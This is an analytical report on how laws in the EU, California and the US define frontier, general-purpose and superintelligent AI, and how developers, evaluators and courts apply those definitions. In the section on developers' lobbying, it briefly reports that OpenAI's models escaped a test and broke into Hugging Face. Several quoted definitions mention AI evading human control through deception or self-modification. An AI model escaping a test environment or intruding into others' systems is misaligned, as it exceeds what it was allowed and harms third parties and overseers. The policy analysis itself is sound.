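# How legal definitions of frontier and general-purpose AI are written, and how developers, evaluators and courts take them up

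## What a legal definition of advanced AI does

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence give developers duties, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents, but only for models that meet the law's definitions. The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" and a higher tier, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a "frontier model". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the California law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. These terms do not cover the same models, though people often use them interchangeably.

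Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, falls between the European and Californian thresholds. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, a fairly firm figure because Meta disclosed the size of the model and of its training data. That is almost four times the 10^25 operations above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but well under half the 10^26 above which California's definition starts.

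Classifying a model as having systemic risk has practical consequences for Meta. In the EU, the provider of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to the European Commission's published answers on the Act. Meta offers Llama's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download, and providers of free and open-source models can avoid much of the Act's paperwork, but no model with systemic risk qualifies for that exemption. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027. After that, Meta faces powers that the Commission gained in August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists them as evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3%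 of global turnover or €15 million.

The same model creates no duties for Meta in California, though a larger one might. According to the National Law Review's summary, the developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report, set up internal channels for whistleblowers, and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is at stake.

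### A switch, where science wants a description

European and Californian law treat Llama differently because lawmakers set different thresholds, not because they disagree about any fact concerning the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that California's governor requested before SB 53, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and subjects whoever exceeds it to more scrutiny. The rule has no intermediate category, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations falls outside California's definition just as a student's small project does.

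Researchers use definitions of frontier AI to describe how the field changes, so it is sensible for their thresholds to rise with the field. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released, though elsewhere the group uses the top five. Neither definition creates a filing requirement.

It would make an awkward law, though, because a developer could not know whether its next model would rank in the top ten without knowing what its rivals were about to release. California's legislature requires the California Department of Technology, when it reviews the state's definitions each year, to consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will cover them. A fixed number makes this easy to tell, but it stays the same as the models it was meant to single out change.

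The California report shows how far the descriptive and legal uses can diverge. Bommasani and colleagues introduce frontier models as the most capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) and name eight examples from March 2025. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models thought to have used more than 10^25 operations in training, only one of the eight, xAI's Grok-3, has an estimate above 10^26. Four others, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S, are not on the list at all. The report used "frontier model" correctly in its ordinary sense, but three months after it was published, the term had a statutory meaning that excluded most of its examples.

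### Models, systems and operations

A model, in the technical sense, is the trained component, a large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system combines a model with an interface, filters, and perhaps access to the web or to a company's files. GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The AI Act depends on this distinction. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. One company can therefore have duties for a model while another has duties for a recruitment tool built on it, and the first company must give the second documentation.

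California's vocabulary is looser. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system" of a certain sort, so a model is a kind of system. This probably matters little for deciding who is covered, because the test for coverage is about training models. It may matter more when someone has to separate the model's part in a harm from that of the software around it, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially.

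Both laws measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for decimals, and training compute is the total number used to train a model. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a measure of speed. The European threshold is 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion, and California's is ten times that. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates that, at the prices of the time, a training run would cost about $10 million at the European threshold and about $100 million at California's. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the lower threshold would catch far more companies than European lawmakers expected, since many firms could spend $10 million on a training run and very few had spent $100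 million.

### Proxies and their errors

Lawmakers worry about models that could help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. They cannot measure this risk directly, so they use training compute as a proxy. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, but both relationships are approximate. Bommasani and colleagues list what training compute does not measure: how widely people use a model, how efficient training methods have become, and how much computation a model uses when it answers.

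Legal definitions use training compute partly because better measures come too late. A developer can estimate compute when budgeting, whereas test results exist only after training, and effects on society only after release. Compute is also fairly well standardised, but it is less clear whether outsiders can check it. Epoch AI often has to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Mistral Large 2, which rests partly on such scores, is 2.1 × 10^25. If that estimate is too high by the same factor, the model falls just under the European threshold. Mistral presumably knows the true figure, but outsiders have to guess to some extent.

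A proxy is over-inclusive when it catches models that do not pose the risk, and under-inclusive when it misses models that do. The European threshold has attracted both complaints. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, raised both when he told the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models probably exceeded the threshold and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

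The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for providers, said in a statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that a threshold that once picked out a handful of models might soon include too many. Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the problem. The Act reserves its upper tier for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and by late 2026 it is hard to argue that a model from mid-2024 does. California's threshold of 10^26 is heading toward the same problem, but later. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above that level. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

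Under-inclusion is harder to measure, because the models a definition misses are not on the list of those it covers. Aspen Digital records the objection that general-purpose models of any size can produce misinformation, bias and privacy violations, and that a compute threshold may tempt developers to keep their models just below it. The Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly argues that a biased model can pose a systemic risk if enough people use it, even if it is far from the technical frontier. How serious these omissions are depends on the law's purpose. Failure to cover widespread bias is a strong objection to a definition meant to capture every large social effect of AI, but a weak one to California's, whose stated concern is catastrophe.

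The AI Act allows for correction when its threshold misclassifies a model. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way, and the Commission can designate a model that is below it. California's definition allows neither, so it is easier to apply, but any mistake remains until the legislature amends it.

### Binding law and guidance

The 10^25 figure is in the AI Act itself and binds everyone. The Commission also set a figure of 10^23 in guidelines issued in July 2025 to help providers decide whether they have a general-purpose AI model. Under the guidelines, this is roughly a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, and was trained with more than 10^23 operations. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, that a model above the figure may exceptionally fall outside the category and one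 below may fall inside, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In the same passage, however, the Commission says that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider who disagrees with the 10^23 test can ignore it, but may then have to defend its own reading to the Commission, which wrote the test and can impose fines. Most companies will probably treat the number as law. The Code of Practice has a similar in-between status. Signing it is a recognised way to show compliance, but the European Parliament's researchers point out that only harmonised standards would create a legal presumption of compliance. These are formal technical standards, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

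### Three meanings of adoption

To say that industry or the courts have "adopted" a legal definition can mean three quite different things.

A writer may adopt a legal term without its legal test. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press explainer, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. The term is California's, but the test is close to the AI Act's test for systemic risk, and the definition uses "system" instead of "model". The explainer goes on to give the legal thresholds correctly, and there is little wrong with it as journalism. But how often people write "frontier model" is almost no guide to how many of them apply California's test.

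Developers adopt a legal test in practice by acting on it. In August 2026 Mistral AI (2026) published a summary of the training data for Ministral 3 8B, a small model with about eight billion parameters, with boxes ticked for text and images. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish such a summary. The Commission associates its 10^23 figure for training compute with models of around one billion parameters, so a model of this size is an ordinary case. The summary is evidence that Mistral treats the model as covered, but it does not show whether anyone there calculated the compute or simply found it easier to fill in the form than to argue.

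Adoption by ruling requires an authority or a court to apply the definition to someone in a binding decision. Suppose Meta told the Commission that Llama 3.1 405B no longer matches the most advanced models. If the Commission rejected the argument, it would confirm the classification by a formal decision. If Meta then sued and lost, the definition would have passed the strongest test available. A presumption that no provider has contested has not yet been tested.

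The way companies apply a legal definition can be fragile when there are no rulings on what it covers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and a great many decided they were not.

### Who can change what

Experts come first in the sequence and have no formal power. They supply terms, measures and warnings from which others choose. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener credited the governor's expert group with the ideas behind the new provisions of SB 53. The experts had advised judging any threshold by how early a developer can tell whether it applies, how hard the quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it, and the statute adopts much the same three criteria for the Department of Technology's yearly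 review. The experts had also advised against using training compute alone, but it is the only numerical threshold in the statute's definition of "frontier model", although most of the law's duties apply only to developers who also exceed a revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Legislatures write the definition and decide who else may change it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a bill's sponsors responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation.

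That last deletion explains much of the difference between the European and Californian regulators. The European Commission can move the threshold, designate individual models, accept or reject a provider's objections and publish its own interpretation of the law. The California Department of Technology can only make recommendations, which the legislature is free to ignore. The first are due by 1 January 2027.

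Developers cannot change the text of a legal definition, but they control the facts it applies to. They decide how much compute to use and whether to release a model in Europe. They are also the first to classify what they have built, and often only they have the data to do so. They also lobby, sometimes for stricter rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

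Evaluators, the institutes and companies that test models for dangerous abilities, decide for themselves what to test, and their choice creates no legal duty for anyone. Their results can still matter in Europe, where the Commission may consider benchmarks and evaluations when it designates a model below the compute threshold.

Courts interpret the definition last, and only when someone brings a case. A regulator's guidelines, a developer's self-classification and an evaluator's list each rest on a reading of the statute, and a court can reject any of those readings.

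## Which expert terms became legal terms

Researchers coin names for advanced AI much faster than legislatures adopt them. Five of these names have entered law or come close: "AI system", "foundation model", "frontier AI", "dual-use foundation model" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Statutes now in force define AI systems, foundation models and frontier models. "Dual-use foundation model" was an American legal category for less than fifteen months. Two companies once shared technology and money on terms that depended on AGI, but no major statute makes a developer's duties depend on it.

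### AI system

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote the definition that many AI laws now start from. Its 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This fitted chatbots badly, because they mostly produce text, which is not obviously any of those outputs, and nobody writes down a chatbot's objectives in full. In November 2023 the OECD's members replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones and added content to the list of outputs. They also made inference central to the definition, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

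European legislators reached political agreement on the AI Act a month later and adopted the OECD's new wording almost whole. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had relied on an annex of programming techniques that included ordinary statistical methods, so a good deal of conventional software would have counted as AI. The legislators dropped the annex and slightly rearranged the OECD's text. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as ways in which systems differ. The Act puts both into the definition. A system must operate with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional. The autonomy requirement probably excludes little, because it is hard to think of software that infers its own outputs without any autonomy.

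The U.S. Code still uses the older version of the OECD's definition of AI, from 2019, because Congress legislated in 2020. That version refers to human-defined objectives. President Trump's order on AI policy in the Federal Register (2025) adopts the U.S. Code definition by cross-reference. So does the FRONTIER Act, a bill for the U.S. Congress (2026), which also gives "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the same meaning. California legislated in 2025 and used the newer "explicit or implicit" wording. A large language model probably meets both versions, so the difference has mattered little so far.

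The OECD's definition of AI spread partly because adopting it commits a government to little. It covers spam filters as well as the largest models, so a legislature that adopts it still has to decide which AI systems to regulate.

### Foundation model

In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, with Rishi Bommasani as lead author, proposed the name "foundation model" for any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished in itself but supports many products. Some colleagues disliked the term from the start, including the computer scientist Jitendra Malik, who called the models castles in the air with no foundation at all.

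The term "foundation model" appeared four months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use and had no obvious place for a model without one. This gap was hard to ignore after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The European Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 gave foundation models their own article and defined them as trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".

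That autumn the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead. The compromise kept binding rules but changed the term to "general-purpose AI model", which is close to the "general purpose AI system" that member states had used in their own draft. The test also changed. Under the final Act, a model qualifies if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, and training on large amounts of data appears only as an example. The Act thus defines a model by what it can do, rather than by how people make it and what they can turn it into, as Stanford's definition does.

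In a footnote to their California report, Bommasani and colleagues treat "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" as names for the same thing. This is right for the well-known language models but less reliable for specialised ones. A model trained on worldwide weather data might count as a foundation model in Stanford's sense if meteorologists can adapt it to many forecasting jobs, but the European Commission's guidelines give weather modelling as an example of something too narrow to count as general-purpose.

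The Parliament's definition was not adopted in the final European text, but its wording reappears in California law. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". It even repeats the Parliament's slightly odd "distinctive", where the final European text has "distinct". It is unclear whether California's drafters worked from the Parliament's text or from something that had already copied it.

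### Frontier AI

The best-known early definition of "frontier AI" comes from a July 2023 paper by the policy researcher Markus Anderljung and co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It covers highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The word "could" brings in models that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous, but it also makes the definition difficult to apply. The researchers accepted that regulators would need something more precise, and training compute was one candidate.

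Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body open only to companies that build frontier models. The Forum defined these as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, and did not require them to be dangerous.

The British government took a similar approach for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its discussion paper defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, also covered some narrow AI with harmful capabilities. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to publish safety frameworks. Their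 definition covered "models or systems" and dropped "today's", so the comparison is with whatever models are most advanced at the time. Neither summit text specifies how to measure a match, or how far a model can fall behind the leader before it no longer counts as frontier AI.

The AI Act applies nearly the same test to its upper tier but uses the term "high-impact capabilities" instead of "frontier". California enacted the term "frontier model" but defined it by a compute threshold instead of the comparison.

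The Trump administration has since added another test for frontier models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates the category of "covered frontier model". Agencies develop a classified benchmark of a model's ability in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold. Developers cannot look up the threshold, but under a voluntary scheme they can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. They may then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a licensing requirement. A defence bill in the U.S. Congress would leave even more to an official's discretion by defining a frontier model as a general-purpose, foundation or other large-scale model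 that the Secretary of Defense designates.

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreed definition of frontier AI. It lists definitions based on relative capability, danger, training compute and mixtures of these, as well as the view that the term is hype.

In a 2024 article on the harms of terminology, Gina Helfrich argues that "frontier AI" names a hypothetical category and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes towards speculation about human extinction. Helfrich also objects that the image of a frontier recalls colonial expansion and presents whoever gets there first as a pioneer. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred civil society organisations complained in an open letter that the meeting had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Ravindran and colleagues object to the word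 on more practical grounds. They would count the smallest model that does a job well as being at the frontier, and they worry that India will otherwise measure itself against the world's most expensive training runs.

Defenders reply that a narrow term is meant to leave things out. Anderljung and his co-authors wanted heavy duties for only a few developers and did not present this as a substitute for rules on bias, privacy or employment. On this argument, a law about severe risks competes with a law about discrimination only if legislators have time for just one of them.

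The criticism that the category is hypothetical is weaker, at least for cyberattacks, now that an administration hostile to AI regulation has its signals intelligence agency assessing these models. The complaint about attention is stronger, because legislators' time is limited. The criticism of the metaphor may be correct, but it would apply equally to a statute that used the same threshold and called the models "large". Companies do benefit from the word "frontier", though, because a developer that tells regulators it meets the definition, and so has duties, is also telling investors that it is among the leaders.

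### Dual-use foundation model

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), combined Stanford's term "foundation model" with "dual-use", an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. It defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with "at least tens of billions of parameters", that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

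A company could not easily tell whether a model met this description, especially before training it. The order therefore directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, reporting was required for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a lower number for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a month before Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI places above the general threshold. That threshold may therefore never have brought a finished general-purpose model into the order's central category, although companies also had to report training that they were planning.

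Parts of the definition outlasted the order. California's law and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, both use the figure of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The bill also repeats the clause about easy modification almost word for word, but applies it to artificial superintelligence.

### AGI and the contract that depended on it

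AGI usually means AI that equals or exceeds human performance across all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is roughly how the International AI Safety Report defines it. Bommasani and colleagues quote that definition and add that experts disagree about how to define and measure AGI, and about whether anyone can build it.

In November 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to settle how to measure AGI. They proposed levels that rank a system by how well it performs compared with skilled adults and by how general it is. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile. The chatbots of 2023 were only "emerging". The paper did not fix the list of tasks, so nobody could use it to certify a system's level.

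*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It sets out a fixed list of ten domains, based on a psychological theory of human intelligence, and each counts for 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

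The scores show where a model is weak and make claims about AGI easier to dispute in detail, but they would work poorly as a legal trigger. They weight abilities equally, whereas a regulator worried about weapons would not give hearing the same weight as reasoning. A developer could stay under a 90% threshold by leaving out memory or audio while the model became more dangerous in every other respect. The score can also be measured only after training.

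OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger reason than any legislature to define AGI precisely. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins with OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The companies needed a more definite test for their contract. According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The agreement therefore used profit as a proxy for intelligence, much as legislators use compute as a proxy for danger.

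OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature announcement (Fortune, 2025). The fear had some basis, since OpenAI stood to gain from making one. Elon Musk's 2024 complaint against OpenAI also challenged this sole power to decide, by asking a court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI. Under new terms announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue until the panel confirmed it. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's licence for models and products now ran to 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so much less depended on the panel's decision than had once depended on OpenAI's. The deal also set a compute threshold for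 any model that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI before a declaration.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract again, making the licence non-exclusive. OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder reports the same. If so, the companies replaced the test with dates before the panel had ruled on anything.

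Legislatures have mostly avoided the problem of defining AGI by not using the term, or by using it where its exact meaning doesn't matter. Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026 sets up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on advanced AI and AGI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. The committee must also assess where AI is heading and report to Congress by the end of January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Officials can plan for AGI without agreeing on exactly what it is, but a company facing a fine would need a precise definition. Even with better tests, a law meant to prevent disasters on the way to AGI would have to apply before AGI exists.

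### Superintelligence

"Superintelligence" has a legal definition in the United States, but it differs from the meaning researchers give the word. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, which Congress based on the OECD's 2019 text. The order's term therefore covers even a spam filter. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the phrase was already a term of art. Researchers use it for AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field.

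The expert meaning of "super intelligence" played little part in President Trump's choice of the term for AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation the order cites is a poll of the president's social media followers, in which 65% preferred the name to "superior intelligence". The order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts as they were, so it has not changed anyone's legal duties. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition, but no draft appears to have been published by early December.

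Two bills define "superintelligence" in roughly its older sense. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires three characteristics together: long autonomous operation in pursuit of broad objectives, performance at or above the human level across most domains, and a potential capacity to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Companies' duties under the bill depend on training compute, not on this definition. A developer with a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a federal testing programme or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would study superintelligence and options for managing it, including nationalisation. AGORA still listed the bill as proposed in February 2026.

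The other bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders and Casar, would prohibit the development or deployment of any system that meets its definition. A system meets it if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first condition is close to common definitions of AGI, and on a generous reading of "broad range" it might already cover models on sale. A court would have to decide this without a numerical threshold. No statute in force in the United States or the European Union appears to define superintelligence in this stronger sense.

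### Why some terms lasted

A term's neutrality between companies does little to explain whether it became a legal term. Four of the largest developers adopted "frontier" within weeks of the 2023 paper and formed an industry group around it, yet the word went on to have more legal uses than any competing term. The three governments that resisted the Parliament's rules on foundation models had national companies to protect, but they objected to the duties rather than the term, and "general-purpose AI model" carried duties too. The explanation fits AGI best, because one company had written the term into its charter and, for years, had the sole contractual right to declare AGI achieved. But a legislature could still have written its own definition of AGI.

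Measurability does not explain which terms became legal terms. Nobody can measure whether software "infers" or whether data are "broad", yet both expressions are in force. AGI has had a percentage score since October 2025, but no statute uses it. A vague term can remain in use if a number or an official settles the hard cases, and lawmakers seem to want something measurable next to it. California, Executive Order 14110 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill all pair a loose description with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and Executive Order 14409 pairs one with a classified test.

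Timing has more to do with a law's final wording. The OECD finished its revision a month before the European deal, which adopted the text almost unchanged. Anderljung and his co-authors published four months before a summit whose organizers needed a subject. But Morris and colleagues published their levels of AGI in November 2023, in time for every American bill discussed here, and legislators did not adopt them.

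The remaining explanation, that a term lasts when an institution needs it, fits best. European legislators needed a definition of AI that their trading partners could accept. The British government needed a summit topic narrower than AI in general. "Dual-use foundation model" is the most revealing case, because its number and some of its phrasing were reused elsewhere, while the name disappeared with the order that had used it. AGI mattered to Microsoft and OpenAI only while their contract depended on it. The explanation is a little too easy, since one can find some institution behind any term that succeeded. It is more convincing for the defence act, where Pentagon planners had a use for the term AGI and Congress wrote it into law for them, long after experts had failed to agree on its meaning.

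## How lawmakers draw the line around advanced models

Lawmakers usually combine four devices to pick out advanced models: a description of what a model can do, a threshold of training compute, a test of the developer's size or spending, and a power for officials to designate models or move the threshold. California's SB 53 best shows how legislators choose among them, because two committee analyses and the letters printed in them record who asked for what.

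### Descriptions of function

The AI Act first defines general-purpose models by description, without a numerical threshold. Article 3(63) covers models that are competent across many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products, however the provider releases them. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

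Articles 3(64) and 3(65) define the terms used for the upper tier. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. "Systemic risk" is a risk specific to such capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products built on it.

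Article 51 of the EU AI Act places models in the upper tier based on their capabilities. A model with high-impact capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk, and nobody has to show that it endangers anyone. The definition of systemic risk matters mainly afterwards, if a provider argues that its model is an exception.

California's three-part description of a foundation model can exclude models even above the law's high threshold of 10^26 operations. A company could use that much compute on a model that only designs proteins, and the model would probably not be "designed for generality of output". A specialised model can therefore fall outside California's law either because it is small or because it is narrow.

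### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Negotiators settled on the figure in December 2023, and in answers published that month the Commission said it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. In effect, the negotiators set the threshold just below the best models of the time. The Act's recitals describe training compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability.

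American officials set a much higher threshold. Executive Order 14110 had used 10^26 operations some weeks earlier, and SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law, adopted the same number in 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, puts the most advanced models of the time at about a tenth of that level and describes the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

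The staff acknowledged that the threshold might be too high or too low. They thought it possible, though unlikely, that GPT-4 could cause the kind of mass harm the bill addressed, and they could imagine a later model of the same size doing so as training data and designs improved. But models at 10^26 might also turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously if other models had used ten, a hundred or a thousand times more compute. The threshold would then need to rise, if only to avoid overwhelming the regulator.

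The 10^26 threshold was meant to be higher than any existing model reached in 2024, but by the following summer it was meant to describe the leading models. The same committee's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, reproduces a proposed legislative finding that 10^26 "captures the current frontier of foundation model development" and covers only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

Lawmakers in the EU and California chose their training-compute thresholds according to which companies they would cover. Neither group justified its choice by claiming that a model changes at 10^26 operations. This is a reasonable way to set a threshold, but the threshold becomes outdated as soon as more companies can reach it.

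The July analysis also gets the unit wrong. It describes large developers as those with access to 10^26 operations *per second*, which is a speed, but the bill's threshold is the total number of operations used in training. SB 1047 did include a speed in its definition of a computing cluster, which required at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. The error has no legal effect because the statutory text has the unit right.

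### Tests of cost and company size

SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when training began. At the prices Clark estimated in 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, but the two thresholds would have diverged as computing got cheaper. If the price of an operation halved, $100 million would buy 2 × 10^26 operations, and the effective threshold would double without lawmakers amending it.

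The cost test also limited the regulator's power. From 2027 a new state body could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold. If the regulator had found models at 10^25 dangerous and lowered the compute threshold to match, those models would still have fallen outside the law, because a run of that size cost about $10 million. In practice the regulator could have narrowed the law's coverage but hardly widened it. The staff acknowledged part of this problem, noting that the legislature might have to act if runs of 10^26 became cheap and dangerous.

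SB 1047's third threshold covered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result; below that, the original developer stayed responsible. The committee's staff doubted that this could work. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at about 200,000 tokens (word fragments). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The original developer would therefore have stayed responsible for its model after almost any fine-tuning that a stranger could afford.

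A separate Illinois bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with a compute cost above $100 million. Because the bill uses "or" rather than "and", a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is covered even if falling prices bring its compute cost below $100 million.

Revenue tests identify developers that can afford lawyers and safety staff, but they reveal very little about the model. A laboratory with billions in investment but nothing yet to sell falls below California's $500 million revenue threshold, whatever models it trains. The nearest European equivalent measures a model's business users instead of its developer's revenue. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, which lists the criteria for designating models, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business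 users there.

### Powers to designate

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide to place a model in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models already there. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Annex XIII, it must consider not only business users but also the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, the compute used to train it, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark results, and its number of registered end users. The Commission can also amend the compute threshold by a delegated act.

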